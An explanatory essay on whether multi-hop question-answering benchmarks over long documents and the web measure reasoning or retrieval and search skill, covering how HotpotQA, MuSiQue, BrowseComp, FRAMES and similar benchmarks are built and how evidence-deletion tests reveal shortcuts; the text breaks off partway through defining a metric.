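# Do multi-hop benchmarks over long documents measure reasoning, or retrieval and search skill?

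## What a multi-hop score can reflect

In multi-hop question answering, no single passage is meant to hold the whole answer. A language model has to use a fact from one text to reach the next fact or the answer, and each such step is called a hop. Large sets of these questions appeared in the late 2010s, partly because a model could pass most earlier reading tests by matching the question to one sentence. The texts have since grown from a few Wikipedia paragraphs to whole document collections and the open web. Researchers now use the tests to compare search agents, which are language models that call search and reading tools repeatedly before they answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and its main result is usually accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right.

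A multi-hop score can rise because of better retrieval, memorised facts or tricks that suit one task, as *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds lucky searches and repeated attempts. Yet people often read the score as a sign of reasoning, usually because they infer that a model with the right answer must have gone through the steps the question's author had in mind, as Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe in *REALHOP*.

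### One lookup and two hops

Answering "In which city is Columbia University?" takes a single lookup. The question contains the words to search for, and one passage about the university contains the answer.

The question "In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a professor of psychology?" does not name the university. A reader first needs a passage on Hefferline, which gives Columbia University, and then a passage on Columbia, which places it in New York City. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, call this unnamed link a bridge entity, and the second hop cannot start without it. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) reproduces an agent's log on this question. The agent learned from a search that Hefferline taught at Columbia, noted that it still had to confirm the city, searched for Columbia University and answered New York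 City.

The Hefferline question comes from Yang and colleagues' HotpotQA dataset. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) classes it as a real two-hop question because the passages supplied with it mention several universities, so a reader who skips Hefferline cannot tell which one to look at. If the passages mentioned only one university, that reader could answer correctly by giving its city. The number of hops a question needs therefore depends on the surrounding text as well as on its wording.

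Tao and colleagues list three ways a model can answer without following the intended chain, all of which are plausible here. The model may remember where Hefferline taught. A passage that nobody marked as evidence, such as an obituary, may describe him as a New York psychologist. Or a surface cue, such as the only city name in the text, may reveal the answer.

Some multi-hop questions have no bridge. "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" requires two birth dates and a comparison, but it names both people.

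### Three settings

The simplest benchmarks place a few passages in the prompt. HotpotQA's version supplies ten paragraphs. Two are the gold evidence, the passages that the benchmark's makers marked as needed for the answer, and the other eight are distractors, which look relevant but do not support the right answer.

Long-document benchmarks also put all the evidence in the prompt, but the prompts are far longer, and the model has to locate the evidence in them. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes two of these benchmarks. Loong has 1,600 questions, each of which typically depends on several complete financial reports, legal cases or academic papers. AA-LCR has 100 questions over sets of documents that average about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

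In the remaining setting, the model starts with the question and a search tool, which searches either the live web or a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 deliberately hard fact-finding questions, uses the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) keeps 830 of those questions and replaces the web with 100,195 saved documents. A program called a retriever ranks these documents for each query, and in the main set-up the model sees the first 512 tokens of each of the top five.

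The choice of setting can change a score substantially. Yang and colleagues tested one model on the same development questions twice, once with the ten paragraphs and once with ten that a search program had picked from all of Wikipedia. The model's F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 58.3 to 34.4. Almost all of the drop was on bridge questions, where F1 fell from 59.1 to 30.4, compared with a fall from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions. A comparison question usually gives the search program both names it needs, while a bridge question leaves one out, and Yang and colleagues attribute the overall drop largely to the difficulty of retrieving both paragraphs. A reader who saw only the lower score might have blamed the model's reasoning instead. This was a 2018 model with a simple word-matching search, so the size of the gap is out of date.

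### Three skills

When an agent answers correctly with a search tool, its success usually depends on retrieval, search skill and composition. The search engine handles retrieval, which means returning relevant passages for a given query. The model supplies the search skill, deciding what to look for, in what order, what to open and when to stop. It also does the composition, combining the facts it already has into an answer. In the Hefferline log, the search engine returned the two passages, and the model used the first result to form a second query. Composition involved little more than carrying "Columbia" from one passage to the other.

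*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks the company's search assistant to recheck a refund rule that it got wrong. The assistant might never open the governing policy, even though it appears in the search results. It might read the policy but repeat its old answer, or keep searching until it has to stop. The employee doesn't get the right answer in any of these cases, but each would require fixing a different part of the system.

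They also forced the unopened-policy case to happen. For two agents built on open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, they put a gold page at the top of the first list of results. Even with this near-ideal retrieval, the agents often left the decisive source unopened, which is a failure of search skill that a better search engine would not fix. When they instead put the decisive passage straight into the agent's instructions, Nemotron used up its search budget without answering in 19 of 51 episodes. The samples are small (25 questions for one agent and 26 for the other), and half of the runs began with a wrong hint, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary use. But the experiments do show that having the right page on the list, reading it and answering from it are separate events.

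The line between search skill and composition is less clear. Yao and colleagues divide an agent's work into search decision-making and "information synthesis and verification", and they put judging a source's authority and date in the second category. That judgment could also count as search skill, since an agent that distrusts a page will usually search again.

### Two readings of "reasoning"

Whether a multi-hop benchmark measures reasoning depends on which of these skills count as reasoning. In the narrow sense, reasoning means combining given facts. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests on models without instruction training, defines it as "drawing conclusions based on existing information", which excludes finding that information.

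Some researchers define reasoning broadly enough to include finding information. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define it as a search for a connection between concepts through a chain of intermediate ones. They trace the idea to John Locke, who described the mind bringing in other ideas when it cannot compare two directly. Their formal definition requires that both the choice of each step and the decision to stop depend on what earlier steps produced. They count web search as reasoning. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) also define reasoning broadly in *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models*. Their "agentic reasoning" includes planning, tool use and search, in contrast to the older practice of prediction over static inputs.

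The Hefferline question requires almost no composition, but it fits the wide definition well because an agent can't write the second query before seeing the first result. The Conan Doyle question fits it poorly, since an agent can issue both queries at once and then has only a small amount of composition left to do.

The two views also rank the benchmarks in opposite order. On the narrow view, the ten-paragraph setting is the cleaner test because every search the agent has to run adds noise, while on the wide view it leaves out much of what was worth testing. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) takes a position close to the narrow view. It argues that short-answer search tasks mainly stress multi-hop retrieval, and that their makers can raise the difficulty by adding links to the chain. A longer chain needs more searching, but the facts at the end of it may be no harder to combine.

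Some things that raise a multi-hop score are not reasoning, even if reasoning is defined broadly enough to include adapting a search to its results. The retriever, a separate program, ranks the documents, and a model that recalls an answer from training does no search. An agent that keeps rewording one failed query is not adapting to its results, but if the thirtieth rewording happens to find the right page, its answer still scores as correct.

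### Taking the score apart

A little arithmetic separates finding from answering. Sort the questions into those on which the agent found all the evidence and those on which it did not. Let *r* be the share of questions on which it found everything, *c* its accuracy on those questions, and *g* its accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy *A* is then

A = r·c + (1 − r)·g

This needs no assumption about how the agent works. The quantity *c* is often called the conversion rate because it measures how often the agent answers correctly when it has the evidence.

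Take two invented agents. One is a good finder and a mediocre reader of what it finds, and the other has the opposite profile.

| Agent | r | c | A if g = 0 | A if g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.585 | 0.605 |
| Reader | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.585 | 0.655 |

If neither agent ever answers correctly without the evidence, both score 58.5% and tie on a leaderboard. A perfect search engine would raise the reader to 90% but the finder only to 65%, if each agent's conversion rate stayed the same on questions whose evidence it had previously missed. It might not, since questions whose evidence is hard to find may be harder in other ways.

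Now suppose that both agents also correctly answer one in five of the questions for which they didn't find the evidence. The reader has 35 such questions in every hundred and the finder has ten, so the reader gains seven points to the finder's two and moves five points ahead. Because this lead comes from finding the evidence less often, it would be wrong to credit it to better reasoning, even though the reader does convert evidence into correct answers more often.

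In practice *g* is rarely zero. *CORE* (2026) reports that an agent with its search tools removed still answered 4.58% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. This closed-book score is only a rough guide to *g*, because it covers all the questions, not just those where a search failed. An agent that finds half the evidence may also infer the rest, which a closed-book run does not measure. *InterLV-Search* (2026), a benchmark for searches that mix text and images, reports the equivalents of *c* and *g*, and accuracy was consistently higher when the agent had retrieved the target.

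The definition of "found" affects the diagnosis but not overall accuracy. BrowseComp-Plus has on average 6.1 evidence documents per question, of which 2.9 contain the answer. If "found" means all the evidence documents, many correct answers fall in *g*, because an agent can often answer without seeing every relevant document, as *CORE* also observes. If one document containing the answer is enough, those answers move to *c*.

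The formula also covers three skills with only two terms. The share *r* depends on both the retriever and the model's search skill. The rate *c* mostly measures composition, but it also counts answers the agent remembered while the evidence was in view, and it falls when the agent fails to stop and answer. When the prompt contains ten paragraphs, *r* is 1 by construction and accuracy equals *c*. When the prompt contains a long document, the evidence is also present, but no log records whether the model located it, so accuracy doesn't separate locating the evidence from combining it.

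### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They wanted to measure traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and needed a way to ask whether a test measured the trait it was said to measure. A test that does has construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes the idea from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl and notes that AI benchmarks, unlike rulers or scales, measure abstract constructs indirectly. The claim that a multi-hop benchmark measures reasoning therefore needs an argument, which has to begin with what the benchmark's makers mean by "reasoning".

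Such arguments are often missing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. The reviewers advise benchmark makers to measure the parts of a composite ability separately, which for multi-hop questions would mean reporting something like *r* and *c* beside the total. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings on tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, agreed no more closely than rankings on tests of different capabilities.

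A company choosing a model will probably connect the model to the company's own search engine and documents, so the *r* behind a published score comes from a system the company won't be using. The conversion rate is more likely to carry over, though it also depends on how cluttered the results are.

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found two agents within a point of each other in accuracy, but one tended to miss evidence while the other tended to misuse evidence it had found. Developers who train agents need to know the difference, because better queries would help the first agent and better checking of answers would help the second.

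Bean and colleagues warn that weak validity can also lead to poorly grounded policy. The source of a high score affects what a regulator could usefully control. If most of the score comes from the search tool, the ability depends on the model and tool together, so limiting the tool would reduce it. If most of the score comes from combining facts across documents, the model keeps the ability whenever someone gives it the documents.

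## How multi-hop questions are built

How a question is built largely determines how much retrieval, search skill and composition it needs. Benchmark makers have tried to make every hop necessary by instructing writers, generating questions from a database, filtering out questions that a model solves too easily, and hiding names. These safeguards usually work for a particular set of paragraphs or against a particular model, and may fail with others.

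### Crowd workers and linked pages

When Yang and colleagues built HotpotQA, they first gave crowd workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but the paragraphs in most sets had too little in common for anyone to ask a meaningful question about them. So they chose paragraphs using the hyperlinks in the first paragraph of every English Wikipedia article, because a link often marks a relation that someone could ask about. They kept only links to a hand-picked set of pages. This excluded countries, because articles that share nothing else link to them, and technical subjects such as the IPv4 protocol, because crowd workers struggle to write about them.

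Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw a pair of paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both and marked the sentences that supported the answer. About three quarters of the pairs came from linked pages. The rest came from 42 lists of similar things, such as high mountains, and workers wrote comparison questions about them. Some comparisons need only one page. For example, knowing that Iron Maiden is British is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" Yang and colleagues therefore added yes/no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country.

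Yang and colleagues collected 112,779 questions. Workers trying to write two-hop questions can still write ones that need only one paragraph, so the team read samples from the most productive workers. If nearly all of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, they moved that worker's questions into an easy training set, which held 18,089 in all. Their models then answered 60% of the remaining questions with high confidence, and those also went into training. The development and test questions came from the rest, so the test questions are "hard" only in the sense that a 2018 model failed on them. By the team's own count, 92.0% of the development questions were multi-hop, though later tests for shortcuts have cast doubt on that figure.

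### Questions from a database

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA instead of having people write them. They used templates and Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Their program joins two triples that share an entity. For example, one triple records that Summit Entertainment distributed *La La Land*, and another that Bernd Eichinger founded Summit Entertainment. The program combines them into the question "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?"

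For some questions the program also applies one of 28 logical rules, which Ho and colleagues checked by hand. For example, it uses the rule that a father's father is a grandfather to generate a question asking for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The reader has to find his father, the 6th Earl, first, although the question does not mention him.

The program also checks that the first paragraph mentions the bridge entity but doesn't contain the answer, and that the second paragraph mentions the answer. The distractors match the gold paragraphs in type, so a reader can't find the right paragraph just by picking the only one about a film.

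These checks ensure that a two-step path exists and that the first page doesn't give the answer away, but not that a reader has to take the path. Ho and colleagues trained a single-hop model, which looks for the answer in one paragraph at a time, and it reached an average F1 of 86.7 on the full collection of 192,606 questions. They put the 154,878 questions it solved, about 80%, into the training set and drew the development and test sets from the rest. After this selection, a single-hop model scored 8.7 F1 points lower than on HotpotQA. Most of the protection against shortcuts therefore seems to come from keeping questions that a model had already solved out of the development and test sets, and relatively little from the templates.

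### Composing questions and filtering them

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) made this filtering central to their method in *MuSiQue*. They started with single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joined two whenever the answer to one was a name that appeared in the other.

Take "Who was the first President of Namibia?", with the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?", with the answer Hifikepunye Pohamba. Replacing the name in the second question with the first question gives "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Before anyone wrote a combined question, though, the pair had to pass two filters:

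- For the opening question, a model saw only "Who was the first President of Namibia?", with no paragraphs. If it could usually answer such a question, Trivedi and colleagues dropped the pair, since a reader would not need the text.
- For the closing question, a model saw "Who succeeded ___?" with the name blanked out, along with the right paragraph and nine distractors. If it still found Pohamba, the first hop was unnecessary, and the pair was out.

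The filter on closing questions was far stricter. Only 26.5% of closing questions survived it, against 74.5% of opening questions.

Adding hops makes a question harder to answer step by step without making it harder to answer by a shortcut. Suppose a model answers each single-hop question correctly with probability *p*, and answers the last one without the earlier answers with probability *r*. If the steps are independent, the model succeeds with probability at most *p* to the power *k* when it goes through all *k* hops, and with probability *r* when it jumps to the last question, however long the chain is. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.7, going through every hop succeeds at most 81% of the time on two hops and 66% on four, so the model does better on a four-hop question by skipping the first three hops. Trivedi and colleagues wanted *r* well below *p* for this reason.

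The surviving pairs can be joined into longer questions of up to four hops. Answering "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" requires finding that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Other questions have branches. One requires working out that McDonaldization is named after McDonald's and that Horndean is in England, then finding when the first McDonald's opened in England. An agent can look up the first two facts in either order or at the same time.

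Seventeen workers wrote the final wording, and they rejected about 8% of the joins because the two names did not refer to the same thing. The dataset has 24,814 questions, each with 20 paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues picked the distractors with a search query that left out the intermediate answers, which makes the gold paragraphs harder to spot. They also made sure that no single-hop question, answer or paragraph from the training set appeared in the test set, so that a model could not score well by memorising them.

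When they repeated the filtering with models trained on the finished dataset, 79.0% of the closing questions and 87.7% of the opening ones passed. So by the method's own standard, about a fifth of the closing questions could be answered without the first hop. The filters also used language models from around 2020, and a current model may well be able to name Namibia's presidents without any text. Because the filters ran on a small set of paragraphs, passing them is weak evidence that a question needs several hops on the open web, where one page may contain the whole chain.

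The strictness did make the questions harder for models of the time. With equal amounts of training data, the best model's answer F1 was 49.8 on MuSiQue, against 78.0 for people. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the best model scored 79.8 and people scored 83.2. The strictness also led to some strange wording that people would be unlikely to use. One four-hop question asks for the German population of Brazil, which it describes as "the colonial holding in Aruba's continent that was governed by Prazeres's country".

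### Starting from the answer

HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue all start from documents and work towards an answer. For BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, writers pick the answer first and then describe it by properties so obscure that no obvious search query leads to it.

A question might, for example, ask for the title of a 1960s novel whose author had trained as a vet and one of whose translators played competitive chess. Checking a proposed title takes three pages of reading about the book, the author and the translator. But no catalogue lists novels by the author's training or the translator's hobbies, so finding the title could mean ruling out novels one by one. If 5,000 novels fit the date and each takes two pages to rule out, that could take 10,000 pages of reading. The answer is also short, so it is easy to grade.

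However, checking that an answer fits does not show that it is the only one. The writer knows one novel with all three properties but can't easily rule out a second, so an agent that correctly names another novel could be marked wrong.

The questions are hard for a search engine. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, took 232 questions derived from BrowseComp and searched for their answers in an index of 25.6 million English Wikipedia documents. Their method searches once per question, using a carefully worded query. Its recall in the first 100 results was 36.14%, so most of the relevant pages were missing.

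Agents that can search repeatedly now answer more than nine in ten BrowseComp questions. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 91.5% for that model and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* page, which tracks published scores, lists 92.1% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and 91.9% for Meituan's LongCat-2.5 in November. Several agents working together can score higher. According to a table in R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a group in June.

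The gaps between the leading models are too small to rank them. Each developer uses its own harness, the program that supplies the tools and manages what the model can see, and *Jais 3* (2026) warns that BrowseComp scores are not strictly comparable for this reason. LLM Reference lists the earlier Kimi K3 at 91.2% when the harness compressed the history at 300,000 tokens and at 90.4% with a million-token window and no compression. This 0.8-point difference for one model is larger than the 0.6 points between Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra.

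Training an agent to search can make a much larger difference. *Bathys* (2026) reports 66.51% for a nine-billion-parameter model, up from 18.33% for its base model. Better composition alone probably doesn't explain a gain of 48 points.

### Questions that need several articles

In *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024) designed FRAMES, a set of 824 questions, to require more work after the search than BrowseComp, where an agent that has found the answer has little left to do except check it. They first asked a language model to write the questions from several Wikipedia articles at once. More than 30% of the results contained invented questions or answers, and the model struggled to write questions that strictly needed more than four articles. They then gave people the same core instruction. About 36% of the final questions need two articles, 35% need three, 16%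 need four, and some need as many as 15.

One question requires adding five to the year North America's largest country was founded and writing the result in Roman numerals. The country is Canada, and taking its founding as 1867 gives 1872, or MDCCCLXXII. The founding year is easy to look up, and the remaining steps are arithmetic and a change of notation. About 36% of the questions instead give several constraints that together identify one answer, such as an airport near the intersection of two named highways.

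Krishna and colleagues had people re-check the questions three months later and removed 5.5% because their answers were no longer true. They also added dates to questions whose answers might change, and dropped yes/no questions because a guess would be right half the time.

To limit the use of memorised facts, the FRAMES annotators wrote questions that need a calculation or another operation on top of the lookup. This doesn't help if the model already knows the facts, since a model that remembers when Canada was founded can add five to the year without reading anything. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, answered 40.8% of the questions correctly with no documents. With every needed article in the prompt it answered 72.9% correctly, and about 80% of its remaining errors were on questions involving calculation, tables or a final conversion such as Roman numerals. Those errors can't be retrieval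 failures, so FRAMES seems to test composition more than BrowseComp does. The number of articles is still only a rough measure of the number of hops, since a page the annotator didn't use may hold two of the facts.

### Hiding names by degrees

Writing questions by hand is slow, and Wu, He and colleagues (2026) automated it in *DeepResearch-9K*. They took 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, had a language model extract names, places and dates, and built 3,000 new questions around these at each of three levels.

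| Level | Chain | What is hidden | Average tool calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facts about one entity | Main names replaced by close descriptions | 4.30 | 72.47% |
| 2 | Three entities in a row | Names, dates and places for one or two key entities | 10.74 | 71.33% |
| 3 | Five or six entities in a row | All names, exact dates and exact places | 20.23 | 23.73% |

The accuracy figures are for Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, a search agent from Alibaba. Wu and colleagues treat the number of tool calls as the main measure of difficulty. But between levels 1 and 2 the calls more than double and accuracy falls by only about one point, so more searching does not by itself lower this agent's accuracy much. Between levels 2 and 3 the calls double again and accuracy falls by 47.6 points.

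By a rough calculation, longer chains leave some twenty points or more of that drop unexplained. A level 2 chain has two links and a level 3 chain has four or five. If every level 2 error came from a broken link and links broke independently, the agent's 71.3% score at level 2 would mean it gets each link right about 84.5% of the time. At that rate it would score 51% on chains of four links and 43% on chains of five, around twice what it actually scored. Each link may also matter much less than this, since adding one between levels 1 and 2 lowered the score by only a point.

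Much of the rest of the drop probably comes from the hidden names. A description like "the telecommunications expert" contains no rare word for a search engine to match, which hurts retrieval. The agent also has to guess whom the description refers to before searching for the next link, which takes search skill. Composition can't account for much of the drop, because the answer is the name of the last entity in the chain.

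Agents may also rely on memory when they guess. One level 3 question from Wu and colleagues starts with a legendary lawgiver who confronted a monarch, then leads to a mountain, a monastery, an old biblical manuscript and finally a library. In its log, the agent identifies Moses and Mount Sinai before its first search. An agent with less general knowledge would have needed to look them up.

Some of the errors may come from the questions rather than the agent. The same question describes the library's city as one "that was once divided during the Cold War", and the marked answer is Leipzig University Library, but the divided city was Berlin. The agent accepted Leipzig because it was in former East Germany. An agent that took the clue literally might have chosen a library in Berlin and been marked wrong. Wu and colleagues check the questions with automatic rules, whereas Krishna and colleagues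 had people confirm each answer against its Wikipedia pages. Because a language model writes the clues, other questions could easily contain similar mistakes, and longer chains leave more room for them.

The last drop mostly reflects the difficulty of finding information, though memory and faulty clues also contribute. The three levels that Wu and colleagues use don't separate the effect of chain length from that of hidden names. Doing so would require a version of level 3 with the names left in, or a version of level 2 with all the names removed.

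### What the wording gives away

Even the hardest questions in DeepResearch-9K give the steps of the chain in order. An agent has to identify the lawgiver, but the question already links the manuscript to the library. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) classifies questions by how much of this help they contain, and illustrates the classification with three questions that have the same answer, the Australian former footballer Graham Cornes.

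| Type | Question | What the agent already has |
|---|---|---|
| Path-hinting | Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes? | Every step, in order |
| Specification-hinting | Which former footballer on radio station 5AA is at least 20 years older than his wife, a 2007 Labor candidate? | A set of constraints that only the answer meets |
| Hint-free | Who is the father of Kane Cornes? | A starting point |

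To answer the path-hinting question, an agent looks up Kane's brother Chad, then Chad's stepmother Nicole, then her husband. The hint-free question relies on the same facts but requires more composition. The agent has to discover this route itself and infer that the husband of Chad's stepmother is Kane's father, which is true only if the brothers have the same father.

*Demystifying Deep Search* builds its WebDetective benchmark from hint-free questions that would take a single lookup on the ordinary web. It takes one-step questions from Wikipedia, removes the link between the starting page and the answer so that an agent has to take a longer route, and looks for the shortest remaining path. It keeps a question only if a strong model fails it from memory, solves it with all the evidence, and fails again when any one piece is missing. After people checked the questions that passed, 200 remained.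 The resulting paths can be unnatural, since nobody who wanted to know who Kane Cornes's father is would normally look up his brother's stepmother. But a researcher often does have to start from a bare question and find out which connections matter.

*Demystifying Deep Search* uses HotpotQA as its example of path-hinting and BrowseComp as its example of specification-hinting. These types describe individual questions better than whole benchmarks. By Yang and colleagues' count, 15% of HotpotQA's development questions ask for something that has several properties at once, and its comparison questions have no chain to spell out. DeepResearch-9K's level 3 questions spell out the path but replace each name with constraints. The question about the Earl of Exeter's grandfather doesn't state its path, but anyone who knows what "paternal grandfather" means can work it out.

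*Demystifying Deep Search* argues that a constraint question mainly tests filtering. The question already describes the answer, so the agent only has to check candidates against the constraints and never has to decide which connections are worth following.

This is a fair description of the Graham Cornes question. A radio station has a limited number of presenters, so an agent that starts there can check each one. It is less convincing for a question like the one about the novel, where no constraint produces a list the agent could work through. There the agent has to decide which constraint to search first, guess at candidates and change direction when they fail. The starting point matters even in the Graham Cornes question, because Labor had candidates all over Australia in 2007 and starting with them would leave far more people to check. Choosing the order of searches is search skill, but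 it also counts as reasoning under the wide definition.

According to Yang, Han and colleagues, BrowseComp was introduced to measure whether browsing agents can locate short facts that are hard to find on the web. Filtering is one way to locate such facts, so a model that answers the questions by filtering is still showing the skill the benchmark was meant to measure. But a score of 92% is weak evidence that a model can combine facts or decide for itself which connections matter, since the questions require little of either.

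## Tests that remove evidence

A model may answer a multi-hop question without following the steps the question's author intended. To test this, researchers remove evidence that those steps require and ask the question again. If a model can still name the city where Ralph Hefferline taught after the passage about him is removed, it did not need that passage to answer correctly.

### One paragraph at a time

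Min and colleagues first tested a model that can't combine information from different paragraphs. The model, built on the 2018 language model BERT, reads each of a HotpotQA question's ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produces a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer, then returns the candidate with the lowest score. It still reached an F1 of 67.08, compared with 69.76 for the best system on the public leaderboard at the time.

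One of the questions asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. A reader is meant to find that the reserve protects the bonobo, then that the bonobo was once called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer without knowing which animal the reserve protects. Min and colleagues also cut each question to five words starting at the question word, which turns this one into "What is the former name". The model's F1 fell by only 15 points.

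People can also answer many multi-hop questions without all the evidence. Graduate students in natural language processing saw the paragraph with the answer and eight distractors, but not the other gold paragraph. They scored 82.06 on 200 bridge questions, while a different group who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.37.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand according to what a reader needs in order to answer them.

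| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both hops | 27% | The city of the university where Hefferline taught, with several universities in the text |
| Weak distractors | 35% | The government post of the actress who played Corliss Archer, with only one office-holding actress in the text |
| Redundant wording | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, whom the question also describes as the father of modern American shipbuilding |
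| One hop by design | 8% | The release date of an album |

The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. With only 100 questions, the 27% could be off by about nine points either way. Better distractors could make questions like the Corliss Archer one require both hops, since Wikipedia as a whole has many actresses who held office. They wouldn't change questions like the Kaiser Ventures one, because Kaiser Ventures has one founder whatever else is in the text. So even with perfect distractors, only about 62% of these bridge questions would need both hops.

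Comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first, were harder for the single-paragraph model, which did little better than chance on them.

### Closing the shortcut

Harder distractors are one way to repair a benchmark. From 50 candidate paragraphs per question, Min and colleagues picked the eight that the single-paragraph model rated most likely to contain the answer, and the model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84. After they retrained it on paragraphs chosen this way, its F1 rose to 60.10. The model still couldn't combine information from different paragraphs, so it must have used other shortcuts. A lower score with harder distractors is therefore poor evidence that a question now needs two hops.

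In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) created the distractors themselves. One question is about the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked as a software engineer. A reader is meant to learn that he worked for Tata Consultancy Services, then that its headquarters are in Mumbai. But no other paragraph mentions a headquarters, so a reader can find the answer by looking for that word. Their program copies the company's paragraph, changes Mumbai to Delhi, and replaces the company's name with a random Wikipedia title, Valencia Street Circuit. Two paragraphs now mention a headquarters, and a reader needs the link to Warrier to tell that the answer is still Mumbai.

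Jiang and Bansal found a shortcut of this kind in 26 of 50 sampled bridge questions. With the fake paragraphs added, a standard model's exact-match score (the share of answers identical to the marked one) fell from 42.32 to 26.67. On questions it had answered correctly before but now got wrong, its new answer overlapped a fake paragraph 96.3% of the time. This is good evidence that this model had been matching words.

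Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested three newer language models on the same fake paragraphs, and none scored lower. Llama-2-13B went from 50.3 to 51.7. They then built a harder test, in which the added paragraphs form a complete chain leading to a wrong answer. For a question about the seating of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games, they added one paragraph that puts the team's playoff games in another arena and a second that gives that arena's capacity. Four such paragraphs cut the F1 of GPT-3.5 from 78.5 to 43.1 and that of GPT-4 by 14 points.

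But a drop like this could mean either that the model had relied on a shortcut that the new text blocked, or that it had followed the chain properly before and was confused by a near-copy. Adding text can't distinguish these explanations, which is a reason to delete evidence instead.

### Disconnected reasoning

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), by the team that later built MuSiQue, uses deletion of evidence to measure how well models can answer without connecting the passages. Suppose a question asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One passage dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. A model can answer "India" without connecting the two by finding the only passage about a country's independence.

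They call this disconnected reasoning, or DiRe. Their probe runs the model twice on each question, here once without the Cold War passage and once without the India passage, and keeps the answer the model was more confident in. If that answer is right, the model could have answered the question correctly without seeing both facts together. With more than two facts, the probe tries every way of splitting them into two groups (three splits for three facts, seven for four), and one successful split is enough to reach the same conclusion.

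XLNet, a strong model of the time, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points were beyond the reach of disconnected reasoning, which means answering without connecting the evidence. The figure was about the same for a much simpler 2018 model, so most of the apparent progress between the two was in disconnected reasoning. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran the probe on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. It scored almost the same on the probe as on the normal test, as it should if the probe catches disconnected answers. Bhuiya and colleagues report that Llama-2-13B, without special training on HotpotQA, scored 44.2 on the probe and 68.7 on the original questions.

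The probe behind the 17.5 points measures how much a model *could* score without connecting the facts, which may differ from how much it does score that way. A model may follow the chain when both passages are present and guess when one is missing, and the probe would count its answer as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues also admit that the probe is unfair to a model that already knows one of the facts and connects it correctly to the other.

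They also proposed a stricter test. The model sees the question with all the evidence, then again with each fact removed in turn, and must judge each time whether the text is sufficient. It gets credit only if every judgement is right. XLNet models trained to cheat scored 59.8 on the ordinary questions and 40.7 on this version.

Asking the component questions separately shows similar gaps. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, gave a model called RAG passages containing the answers. On chained questions, it answered 76.2% of the first hops and 61.2% of the second hops correctly. It answered 60.5% of the full questions correctly, compared with the roughly 47% expected if it had worked through both hops and its errors were independent.

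### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

The fullest recent deletion study is by Tao and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper introduces the Behavioral Necessity Rate, or BNR. It asks how often a correct answer depends on each hop's evidence. The model first answers a question with everything in the prompt. If it is right, the researchers delete the evidence for one hop, ask again, put the evidence back, and repeat for the next hop. For question *i*, let *nᵢ* be the number of hops and *bᵢ* the number of deletions after which the model no longer gives the right answer. Over the *N* questions that the model answered correctly at the start,

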